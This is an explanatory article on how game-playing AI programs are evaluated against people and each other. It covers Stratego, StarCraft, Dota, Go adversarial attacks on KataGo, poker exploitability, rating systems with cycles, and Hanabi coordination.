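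For two weeks in April 2022, DeepNash played ranked Stratego games on Gravon, an online games site. It won 42 of 50, which put it third in the site's 2022 and all-time rankings. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked on the project, expected it to do very well at the human World Championship.

Sokota and colleagues, who built a later Stratego program, give several reasons to discount the ranking. Most players had left Gravon by then, and its final list for 2022 had only 25 names. The opponents did not know they were playing a program or that its strategy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. In demonstration games at the 2023 World Championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, with losses to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it. Sokota and colleagues had an interest in showing that earlier work fell short, but the 2023 results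 support them, because DeepNash did worse against stronger opponents who knew what they were facing.

### How Ataraxos chooses a move

Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos with search, which DeepNash's designers had considered impractical for Stratego. It has four main parts:

1. **Policy and value.** One network gives each legal move a probability and predicts the result of the game. It learns through self-play, by making moves more likely when they turn out better than expected. A second network learns to arrange the pieces before the game.
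2. **Belief.** After this training, another network studies self-play games in which the true identity of every piece is available. It learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see.
3. **Search.** Before each move, the belief network generates possible versions of the hidden board. From each one, Ataraxos tries its candidate moves and lets the policy network play both sides for up to 40 turns. It then averages the predicted results for each candidate.
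4. **Choice.** It raises the probability of moves with better averages and picks one at random from the adjusted probabilities.

The last adjustment includes a penalty for moving too far from the policy network's original choice. Leaving out a second, smaller penalty, a move's new probability is proportional to

*p* × e^(*q*/β)

Here *p* is the probability the policy network gave the move, *q* is the move's average predicted result, and β is the strength of the penalty. The match described below used β = 0.02. At that setting, if one move's predicted result is 0.02 better than another's, its odds relative to the other move are multiplied by about 2.7. If the network had given the two moves equal probability, their shares would change from 50% each to about 73% and 27%.

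In tests against a fixed program, search raised Ataraxos's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. Without the penalty that keeps search close to the policy network, the rating fell to 1,733, lower than with no search at all. The simulated games assume that both players behave like the network, so without the penalty the program relied on habits that other opponents do not share. Replacing the belief network with the assumption that the opponent moves at random lowered the rating by about 70 points. This is a smaller loss than one might expect in a game about guessing hidden pieces, and the margins of error overlap slightly.

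### Ataraxos in Stratego and three other games

Pim Niemeijer has won four Stratego world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. He played 20 games against the program Ataraxos, winning one, drawing four and losing 15. Sokota and colleagues had told him that the program would not adapt to him, and the games were spread over three weeks so that he could prepare between them. He received $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

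If the games were independent and the players equally likely to win, Ataraxos would have less than a 0.03% chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 games that were not drawn. The games weren't independent, since Niemeijer could learn from each one, but learning should have helped him. At the 2025 World Championship, visitors played another 40 games against Ataraxos and won two.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
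|---|---|---|
| Self-play games in training | 5.5 billion | 160 million |
| Estimated training cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Less than $8,000 |
| Search during play | None | About 1.3 seconds per move |
| World Championship demonstration | 19 wins, 9 losses | 38 wins, 2 losses |

The estimate of DeepNash's training cost is uncertain because it relies on one designer's memory of how long training took. Even if the estimate is far off, Ataraxos would still have been hundreds of times cheaper to train. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

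They used the same techniques in three other games. Barrage Stratego gives each player eight pieces instead of 40, which makes games shorter and luckier. Three leading players, all two-time world champions in this version, played 50-game series:

| Opponent | Version of Ataraxos | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg, ranked 4th | Without search | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot, ranked 3rd | Without search | 36 | 12 | 2 |
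| Pim Niemeijer, ranked 1st | Without search | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked 1st | With search | 31 | 14 | 5 |

Niemeijer did worse in his second series, even though he had already played 50 games against a very similar program. This suggests that search helps against people as well as against other programs, but two series are too few to tell how much.

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, Ataraxos set new records for teams of two to five players. With three players, it averaged 24.86 of a possible 25 points and scored 25 in 90% of games. With five players, it averaged 24.41 and scored 25 in 58% of games. Every player on these teams was a copy of Ataraxos, so the scores do not measure how well it would play with other partners.

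Dou dizhu is a Chinese card game in which one player, the landlord, competes against two cooperating peasants. Ataraxos beat the previous best program, PerfectDou, by an average of 0.20 points per deal over 10,000 deals, each played twice with the roles swapped. Ataraxos has not played a match against people in this game, so the result can't show that it is superhuman.

### AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and the dispute over speed

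In StarCraft II and Dota 2, a program can win by seeing more or acting faster, as well as by planning better. Most arguments about the two best-known results have been about how to tell these explanations apart.

In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two StarCraft II professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. All ten games used one map and one of the game's three factions, which Wünsch did not normally play. AlphaStar could also observe every visible part of the map at once, while human players have to move a camera.

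DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, since it averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either professional, and took about 350 milliseconds to respond to what it saw. Critics answered that an average can hide short bursts. During battles, AlphaStar sometimes exceeded 1,000 actions per minute, and every one could be precise, whereas people's totals include many redundant clicks. The critics' argument is stronger, because a few seconds of perfect control in a battle can decide a game. In January 2019, Komincz beat a newer version that had to move a camera to see different parts of the map. That version had trained for only a week, so its loss doesn't show how much the earlier version's wider view had helped.

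DeepMind then restricted AlphaStar to a camera view and at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Wünsch, by then working with the team, approved the restrictions. AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's official European ladder, on the usual maps and with all three factions. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each faction and ranked above 99.8% of active players. This is much better evidence of strategic skill than the two 5–0 wins, but a more modest result, because ranking in the top 0.2% doesn't show that AlphaStar was better than the best players.

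OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which each of ten players controls one hero. Copies of the same network controlled all five heroes on its team, so it never had to cooperate with an unfamiliar partner. It lost two games against professional teams at the 2018 world championship. In April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. An evenly matched team would win both games a quarter of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence that OpenAI Five was the stronger team. Over the next few days, OpenAI let the public play against it, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games.

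*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists the restrictions on OpenAI Five's matches against OG. Players could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and could not use items that let a player control several units at once. OG knew the full game much better than this smaller version, while OpenAI Five had trained on the smaller version for months. OpenAI Five's wins are evidence of superhuman play only in that version.

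OpenAI Five's interface was also disputed. The system received positions, health and distances as exact numbers, while people have to judge them from a screen. In 2018 OpenAI raised the system's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds and reported no change in how it played. OpenAI took this as a sign that teamwork mattered more than reflexes. This addresses the concern about reaction speed, but not the advantage of having exact distances when judging whether an enemy is within range.

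A fair comparison between a program and human players in a real-time game has to limit at least four things: the program's reaction time, the number of actions it takes in a short period, the precision of those actions, and how much it can see at once. AlphaStar's ladder games handled reaction time, action rate and view better than any earlier test. Neither AlphaStar nor OpenAI Five had to use a physical mouse, so both kept an advantage in precision.

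### A low-cost program on the Generals.io ladder

Generals.io is a simpler real-time strategy game that avoids part of this problem. Two players expand across a grid, most of which they can't see, and try to capture each other's base. Each player makes at most one move every half second, so a program can't win by acting hundreds of times a minute, though it can still move every half second without hesitating or getting tired.

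*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a Generals.io program trained in seven days on four graphics processors. The program played only against its current self, and its only reward was for winning or losing. AlphaStar, by contrast, learned from human games and trained against a league that included programs designed to exploit its weaknesses. OpenAI Five played against its own earlier versions and received extra rewards hand-chosen by its designers.

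That reward creates a problem at the start of training, because two players moving at random on a full-sized map almost never find each other's bases. Straka and colleagues first placed the bases two to six squares apart and increased the distance as the program improved. During matches, the program used a running average of its network's recent versions. This average beat the latest version in head-to-head games, perhaps because it could still handle opponents that the latest version no longer met.

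Over two months in 2026, one unchanged version ran on a laptop and played on the public ladder under two names:

| Opponents | Games | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rated opponents | 1,147 | 946 | 82.5% |
| People rated 100 or higher | 158 | 110 | 69.6% |
| Mithraaaa | 256 | 189 | 73.8% |
| shimatetsu | 50 | 32 | 64.0% |

Mithraaaa and shimatetsu were the two highest-rated human players, and their records include a few games played after the two months. The program finished first in all ten weekly standings, but its lead over the whole ladder is less certain. Straka and colleagues recalculated everyone's Elo rating from 173,776 games, using three settings for how quickly ratings respond to new results, and the program came first with each. With the slowest setting, the chance that another player was rated at least as high was 0.3%. With the fastest, which reflects little more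 than each player's last ten games, it was 25%.

The long series against the two best players are stronger evidence. Straka (2026) says in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* that both knew they were playing a program. Mithraaaa had 256 games to find a weakness in a strategy that never changed and still lost almost three quarters of them. Straka later released the program and its training simulator. Others built on them, and the program has since fallen to second place on the ladder.

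### How matches and ladders compare

These tests differ in what the human players knew and in who could change strategy:

| Program | Main test | Games or hands | Did opponents know they faced a program? | Could the program adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | Match | 44,852 | Yes | No |
| Libratus | Match | 120,000 | Yes | Yes, through repairs |
| Pluribus | Match | 10,000 | Yes | No |
| DeepNash | Ladder | 50 | No | No |
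| Ataraxos | Match | 20 | Yes | No |
| AlphaStar | Ladder | Dozens with each faction | No | No |
| OpenAI Five | Public games | 7,257 | Yes | No |
| Generals.io program | Ladder | 1,147 | The top two did | No |

People who don't know they are facing a machine play as they normally would, so anonymous matches give a realistic picture of how a program does against ordinary opponents. Anonymity also protects the program, because people who know they face a fixed strategy can try something odd and repeat it if it works. Even a high win rate on an anonymous ladder is therefore weak evidence that a program is hard to exploit.

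A ladder's value also depends on who uses it. A program can easily play hundreds of people on a ladder, which shows whether it can handle a range of styles. But most of them will be far weaker than a champion, and a high rank means little if the best players have left, as they had on Gravon. A match guarantees a strong opponent, but the result may depend on that person's style. The Generals.io test had some of the advantages of both, because the ladder kept pairing the program with the two best players.

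The number of games needed to show that one player is stronger depends on the gap in strength and on how much luck is involved. With no draws, a program whose true win rate is 60% needs about 67 games for its expected score to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, and one whose true win rate is 55% needs about 270. Twenty games were enough for Ataraxos only because its lead was so large. In poker, a few thousand hands are enough with AIVAT if the lead is as large as DeepStack's, but Pluribus's smaller lead was only just significant after 10,000 hands.

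More games also give people more time to learn, so the average over a long series can hide a change in results. If a champion loses the first 15 games and wins the last five, the program wins 15–5 but may have a serious weakness. The order of results therefore matters whenever a program can't adapt. Rewards matter too, because finding a weakness can take many losses. Niemeijer could risk a few because each loss cost him only the chance of a $100 bonus, but a ladder player who experiments loses rating points.

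## What win rates and ratings miss

Tournaments and ladders produce a win rate for each pair of players, and a rating system reduces these to one number per player. This works well when stronger players consistently beat weaker ones, but badly when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Ratings also can't reveal a weakness that no player in the pool can exploit.

### How the Bradley-Terry model fits ratings

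The Bradley-Terry model gives each player a positive strength γ and predicts that

P(A beats B) = γ(A) / (γ(A) + γ(B))

In the Bradley-Terry model, a player three times as strong as its opponent should win 75% of the time. A strength of γ converts to an Elo rating of 400 × log₁₀ γ, so a ratio of three is a gap of 191 points. The model makes the same predictions as the Elo formula, but Elo's original method adjusts ratings after every game, while a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the results at once, so the order of the games doesn't matter.

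*Schedule, Rank, Profile* counts a draw as half a win and fits the strengths with a standard algorithm:

1. Start with equal strengths.
2. For each opponent a player has faced, divide the number of games between them by the sum of their two strengths. Add up the results.
3. Divide the player's total wins by that sum to get a new strength.
4. Repeat for all players until the strengths stop changing.

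Once the ratings are fitted, the model predicts each player's actual total number of wins. But many different sets of results have the same totals, and they all produce the same ratings.

The model's main assumption is that one number per player is enough to predict the result of every pairing. If A wins three games for every loss to B, and B does the same against C, the model rates A nine times as strong as C and predicts that A will win 90% of their games. It cannot represent a generally strong player who has trouble with one particular style.

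### A cycle that ratings can't represent

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, each player wins half of their games on average, so all three get the same rating. Equal ratings predict a 50% win rate in every match, but the actual rate is 80% for one player and 20% for the other.

Now add C2, an exact copy of C that wins half its games against the original. A has one more opponent that usually beats it, and B has one more that it usually beats:

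| Player | Wins per 2 games, without the copy | Rating | Wins per 3 games, with the copy | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 1.2 | −53 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 1.8 | +53 |
| C | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The programs play as they did before, but B is now rated 106 points above A. The ratings predict that B will beat A 65% of the time, but B wins only 20% of their games. With more copies of C, the gap would approach 482 points. A developer could therefore raise a program's rating by entering many copies of an opponent that it beats.

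*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a real example from Go. It compares a version of AlphaGo that used only its value network, another that used only its policy network, and an older program called Zen. The value version beat the policy version 70% of the time, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs got two of these three pairings wrong, ranking the policy version above the value version and the value version above Zen.

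### Ratings that allow for cycles

The simplest repair is to give each player more numbers. Balduzzi and colleagues' multidimensional Elo adds two, *x* and *y*, to the ordinary rating. When players 1 and 2 meet, the model adds *x*₁*y*₂ − *y*₁*x*₂ to their rating difference. This term can favour A over B, B over C and C over A at the same time. The model correctly predicted the likely winner in all three Go pairings. However, the extra numbers make the ranking harder to read, and copies of a player can still distort the ratings.

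Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced in the same paper, deals with copies. It works as follows:

1. Convert each win rate *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A win rate of 80% becomes 1.39, 50% becomes 0 and 20% becomes −1.39.
2. Imagine a game in which two people each secretly pick a player from the pool. Each person's payoff is the log-odds that their player beats the other's.
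3. Find an equilibrium of this game, which is a mix of players that no other mix beats on average. If there are several, choose the one that spreads the weight most evenly.
4. Score each player by its average log-odds against that mix.

In the example, A, B and C each get a third of the weight, and all three score 0. When C2 is added, A and B keep their thirds, C and C2 get a sixth each, and all four score 0. Organisers can therefore include every available program without worrying about duplicates.

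One drawback is that a tiny change in one pairing can greatly change the score of a program outside that pairing. Suppose program A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost exactly even. If C is very slightly ahead of A, the three form a cycle and all score 0. If A is very slightly ahead of C, A beats both of the others and gets all the weight, and B's score falls to −1.5, equivalent to about 260 Elo points.

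Nash averaging can also rate programs across tasks, by treating the tasks as opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 19 programs and a human baseline on 54 Atari video games, and the human baseline tied with the best programs. They concluded that the collection was weighted towards games that suited current programs, which had made the programs look better than people. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the method may judge agents on just a few tasks, even when it has data on many others. Nash averaging also prevents organisers from giving an important task more weight by including similar versions of it.

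One paper proposes treating evaluation as an election in which the tasks are voters that rank the agents. This avoids having to put scores from different games on a common scale. But a simple ranking ignores margins, so a narrow lead counts as much as an overwhelming one.

*Deviation Ratings* (2025) prevents copies of an agent from distorting ratings in games with many players and mixed motives, where Nash averaging doesn't apply. The amount of data needed grows quickly, since ten agents can fill the seven seats of a Diplomacy game in ten million ways if an agent may fill more than one seat. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* gives each language model a profile of several skills, fitted to about 38,000 matches among 57 models in 30 games. It separates failures such as timeouts and repeated illegal moves from losses in properly completed games, but it doesn't identify a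 single best model.

The Game Arena still uses Bradley-Terry ratings, which is reasonable if cycles are rare among its models. Organisers can check this by comparing the predicted and actual results of each pairing.

### Cycles in real games

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proved that games like Go contain very long cycles of strategies. In the proof, each strategy in a large group uses its first moves as a code to identify itself. Once two strategies recognise each other, they follow a prearranged table of who should win, and the loser throws the game. The table can contain any cycle. Tic-tac-toe allows 47 such strategies to identify themselves before the result is settled, and Go allows at least 2^1000.

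Nobody trying to win would play like this, so the proof doesn't show that cycles matter in practice. Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that the strategies in a typical game form a spinning top, with strength as the height and the number of cycles as the width. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. It is wide in the middle, where many styles beat one another, and narrows again towards the strongest play.

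To test this, they sorted the strategies in nine games into layers by finding an equilibrium of the whole pool, removing the strategies in it, and repeating with the rest. The layer sizes had the expected shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in human games from two chess sites, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi (Chinese chess). In xiangqi, cycles were most common among strategies with average win rates between 40% and 60%.

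If this is right, a single rating should be most reliable among the strongest players. But the human data come from people trying to win ordinary games, and a program stronger than everyone in that pool may still lose to a strategy designed to beat it. Someone has to search for such a strategy to find out whether one exists.

### Local best response in poker

The leading programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition looked almost equally good at two-player no-limit hold'em. Slumbot, which came second, lost to the winner by only 12 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Like other leading poker programs before DeepStack, the competition's leaders relied on the solution to a simplified game.

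Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested such programs with a method called local best response. It needs access to the program's strategy but doesn't have to compute a perfect reply to it:

1. Start by treating all of the program's possible hands as equally likely, apart from those that include a card the attacker can see.
2. Whenever the program acts, multiply the probability of each hand by how often the program would take that action with it, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
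3. For each bet the attacker could make, calculate how often the program would fold and how often the attacker would win if it didn't. Assume that neither player bets again.
4. Choose the action with the highest expected winnings, or fold if none is better than folding.

Suppose that the pot is 10 chips and the attacker would win 55% of the time if nobody bet again. Checking is worth 5.5 chips. If the attacker bets 10, the program folds half the time. When it calls, it has a better hand than usual, and the attacker wins only 40% of the time. The bet is worth

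0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10) = 6 chips

so the attacker bets.

The table gives the attacker's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand when it could choose from 56 bet sizes:

| Program | Attacker bets in all four rounds | Attacker bets only in the last two |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

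Against this attacker, all four programs lost more than four times as much as they would have by folding every hand, which loses 750. Tournament results had not revealed this weakness. They also did not rank the programs in order of exploitability, since Act1 was the least exploitable of the four but lost to Slumbot in direct play.

The two columns also show how much a program's measured weakness can depend on the attacker's strategy. When local best response bets early, it often makes the program fold before much money is in the pot. Against Hyperborean 2013, waiting to bet increased the attacker's winnings eightfold.

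A low result from local best response is poor evidence that a program is hard to exploit. Lisý and Bowling tested a program that distinguished every possible hand but considered only a few bet sizes. Local best response lost 536 per hand when limited to the same bet sizes, although a perfect attacker with that limit would have won 90. When allowed 56 bet sizes, local best response won 2,403 per hand.

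Ordinary opponents would have more trouble exploiting these programs, because those opponents don't know the exact probability that a program will choose each action. Lisý and Bowling did not test DeepStack or Libratus, which calculate strategies during play.

### Adversaries that beat KataGo

In Go, players place stones on a grid and compete for territory. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program by David Wu, learns through self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and is far stronger than any human in ordinary games.

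Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs for the sole purpose of beating it. These adversaries could only make legal moves, but they could consult KataGo's network as often as they liked. The training differed from normal self-play in three ways:

- The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.
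- When its search reached a position with KataGo to move, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply.
- It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. The researchers later let KataGo search further ahead.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. The flaw was narrow, and a rule against passing early stopped the attack completely.

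The researchers then trained a second adversary against KataGo with this rule in place, and it learned to win without relying on passing. The adversary lets KataGo form a large ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until just one move before.

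The amount of search is measured in visits, which is roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. These are the second adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps it against the adversary but isn't a practical defence, because ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

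The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs, but by the Elo formula, its 97.3% win rate against KataGo would put it about 620 points above a program that beats professionals. Nash averaging would give KataGo, the adversary and an amateur who beats the adversary the same score of 0, because each player beats one of the others. That score reflects KataGo's worst case but doesn't show how strong it ordinarily is.

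People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, learned it from the adversary's game records. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose.

The adversary that beat KataGo also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, without further training. Both programs are stronger than any human, so such a weak player would be expected to lose every game. Other people have since used the ring attack against these two programs and several others.

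### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Wu gave an explanation in the discussion of the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was mainly convolutional, so most of its layers passed information only between neighbouring points on the board. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to count its liberties, the empty points next to it. Wu suggests that at each stone, the network adds that stone's liberties to the count from the neighbour on one side and passes the total to the neighbour on the other. This gives the right answer for a chain with two ends, but in a ring the count can go round repeatedly and include the same liberties two or three times, so a group in danger looks safe.

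Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right. In many positions that KataGo misjudged, it judged correctly once the ring was broken with the inner group still surrounded. Wu estimated that large rings in danger of capture occur in less than 0.1% of games, so self-play did little to teach the network a better way of counting.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary could not win any of 50 games against a new version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

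Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continued training on such positions, which by then covered more variations. The second alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, a design in which every point can exchange information directly with every other point. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

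| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, final adversary from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | The same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
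| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones, as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position prevents the recapture. This attack does not involve rings, so correcting how KataGo evaluates them would not have removed all its weaknesses.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary beat the nine-round version with little search but almost never at 4,096 visits, where the original adversary had won 97% of its games against undefended KataGo. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo against them, so the researchers could include only a limited number.

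Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games by the original adversary, it reduced the attack's estimated chance of success to 24%, from 70% for a purely convolutional network trained on the same human games. Network design therefore affects the weakness, but the mixed network may still be vulnerable to new attacks, since Tseng and colleagues repeatedly found that programs that resisted old attacks lost to new ones.

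Researchers have since looked for ways to find weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for varied situations that a program handles badly, without training an adversary. Such searches could help defenders most, because the computation needed to find attacks had limited the nine-round defence.

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he called the underlying problem "still unsolved", because there are too many variations to cover with examples. In 2026 the KataGo project released transformer networks, which the analysis service AI Sensei describes as significantly stronger in *Transformers are here*, but greater strength alone is not evidence that they are harder to exploit.

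### One design flaw or a general gap

Wu's explanation made it plausible that convolutional networks caused the weakness, in which case the result would mean little for other kinds of program. The transformer test is strong evidence against this. The transformer had learned only from its own games, yet it lost most games to a new adversary and 2.5% of games to the original one at 512 visits. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, had suspected convolutions but conceded the point, while noting that the attack on the transformer looked different. Ju and colleagues' results suggest that convolutions may still make the problem worse.

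Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a more likely cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own habits rarely reaches the positions it misunderstands. In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries when given enough search. It had not forgotten how to answer old attacks while learning to answer new ones, but it failed to generalise to new variations. People usually understand the attack after a few examples. Methods that aim for equilibrium more directly, like the one behind DeepNash, might do better, but these experiments did not test them.

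Wang and colleagues conclude more broadly that a program can become very strong on average without becoming reliable in the worst case, though they acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Critics in the forum discussion questioned whether the contest was fair, since the adversary could query a fixed copy of KataGo millions of times. One compared this to preparing for the chess champion Magnus Carlsen with a perfect simulation of him. The comparison is reasonable for the trained adversary but less so for Pelrine, who won under normal conditions after studying the adversary's games. A human champion who lost to such a trick would probably change strategy after a game or two, while KataGo can't learn until someone retrains it.

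The poker results support the broader conclusion, since programs at the top of a tournament were also highly exploitable. But their weaknesses came from simplifying the game, so the two cases don't have the same cause. Such a gap isn't inevitable either, since Cepheus is both strong at limit hold'em and almost impossible to exploit. In Go and no-limit hold'em, however, nobody can calculate the best reply to a program, so a failed search for weaknesses may only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough.

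## Experiments on playing with unfamiliar partners: Hanabi, Overcooked and Melting Pot

Researchers exposed KataGo's weakness by training opponents to look for one, but in a cooperative game, a program can fail just as badly with a partner who is trying to help. Two agents can both play excellently and still have incompatible habits, as in the game where two players score only if they choose the same letter. Cooperative games therefore measure how well a program can work out what a partner intends and follow conventions that someone else chose, which duels don't measure.

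### How Hanabi makes players interpret hints

In Hanabi, two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Everyone holds their cards facing outwards, so they can see every hand except their own. A player does one of three things each turn:

- Give a hint, which costs the team one of its eight tokens. The player names a colour or a number and points out all of one teammate's cards that match.
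- Discard a card and draw another, which earns a token back.
- Play a card. If it is the next one in its stack, the team scores a point. If it isn't, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

A perfect score is 25. A team can give at most 29 hints in a game, which is too few to identify the colour and number of every card it needs, so good players infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. If nobody has played a red card yet and a partner points out your only red card, you learn only its colour. But the partner probably had a reason to use a token on it, most likely that it is a red 1.

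Experienced players take this further with a move called the finesse. Anna tells Carl that one of his cards is a 2. It is the red 2, which he can't play yet because the red 1 hasn't been played, but Carl will probably assume that he can. Ben, whose turn comes between theirs, sees the coming mistake and wonders why Anna would cause it. Her hint makes sense only if Ben holds the red 1, so he plays his newest card, and Carl can then safely play the 2. The team scores two points from one token, but only because Ben and Carl both reasoned as Anna expected.

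### The Hanabi Challenge and its two tests

In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed Hanabi as a benchmark with two tests. In the first, one learning process controls the whole team, and the goal is the highest possible score. In the second, an agent joins teammates it has never played with. It can first watch them play ten games together, then it replaces one of them for one game. Its memory is cleared before the next trial.

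In the first test, the best learned program for two players averaged 23.92 points. In larger teams, programs with hand-written rules outscored the learned ones. With five players, one of them averaged 24.89, against 16.80 for the best learned program. Each of its hints encodes information about several hands as a single number, and teammates work out their own part by subtracting what they can see. A teammate who doesn't know the code would learn almost nothing beyond the literal hint, so a convention that produces a near-perfect score in the first test can fail in the second.

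For the second test, Bard and colleagues paired eleven learned agents with one another. In two-player games, all scored about 20 or more with copies of themselves. Their scores fell sharply with other partners, and some scored almost zero with everyone else, because the agents had learned different conventions for hints. One agent used colour hints to signal that its partner could probably discard their fourth card, while another used different colours to signal which card to play. None of these agents used the ten sample games, so the results show how incompatible their conventions were, not how hard it would be to learn a partner's conventions by watching.

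Scores from different Hanabi studies are not always comparable. Under the published rules, which Bard and colleagues follow, a team that loses all three lives scores 0. Other researchers let the team keep the points it had. The difference matters most for mismatched partners because they run out of lives more often.

### How other-play removes arbitrary conventions

In a simple coordination game, two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they choose the same one, they both receive its reward, 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together through self-play learn to choose one of the nine, since these are worth the most. But the nine look identical, so two strangers who each pick one of them will match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would do much better to choose the 0.9-point lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

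Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, turned this reasoning into a training method. Ordinary self-play looks for a pair of strategies π₁ and π₂ with the highest expected score J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over every relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, these are the 120 ways of swapping the five colours:

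1. Before each training game, give each player its own random relabelling of the colours. One player's red may be the other's blue.
2. Let both play the same game, each seeing and naming the colours in its own way.
3. Update the strategy from the shared score, as in self-play.

A convention such as "a red hint means discard your fourth card" no longer works in training, because the partner may see the hint as blue. The agents have to communicate in ways that don't depend on a particular colour.

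Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random starting point, and then paired them. The extra task in the table trains an agent to predict whether each of its own cards is safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
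| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with the extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so no one could have predicted the differences in cross-play from them. Other-play recovered most of the lost points, but it removes only conventions that treat particular colours differently. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", an equally arbitrary convention that other-play doesn't remove because swapping colours doesn't change it. The extra task alone helped slightly more than other-play alone, probably because it encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards.

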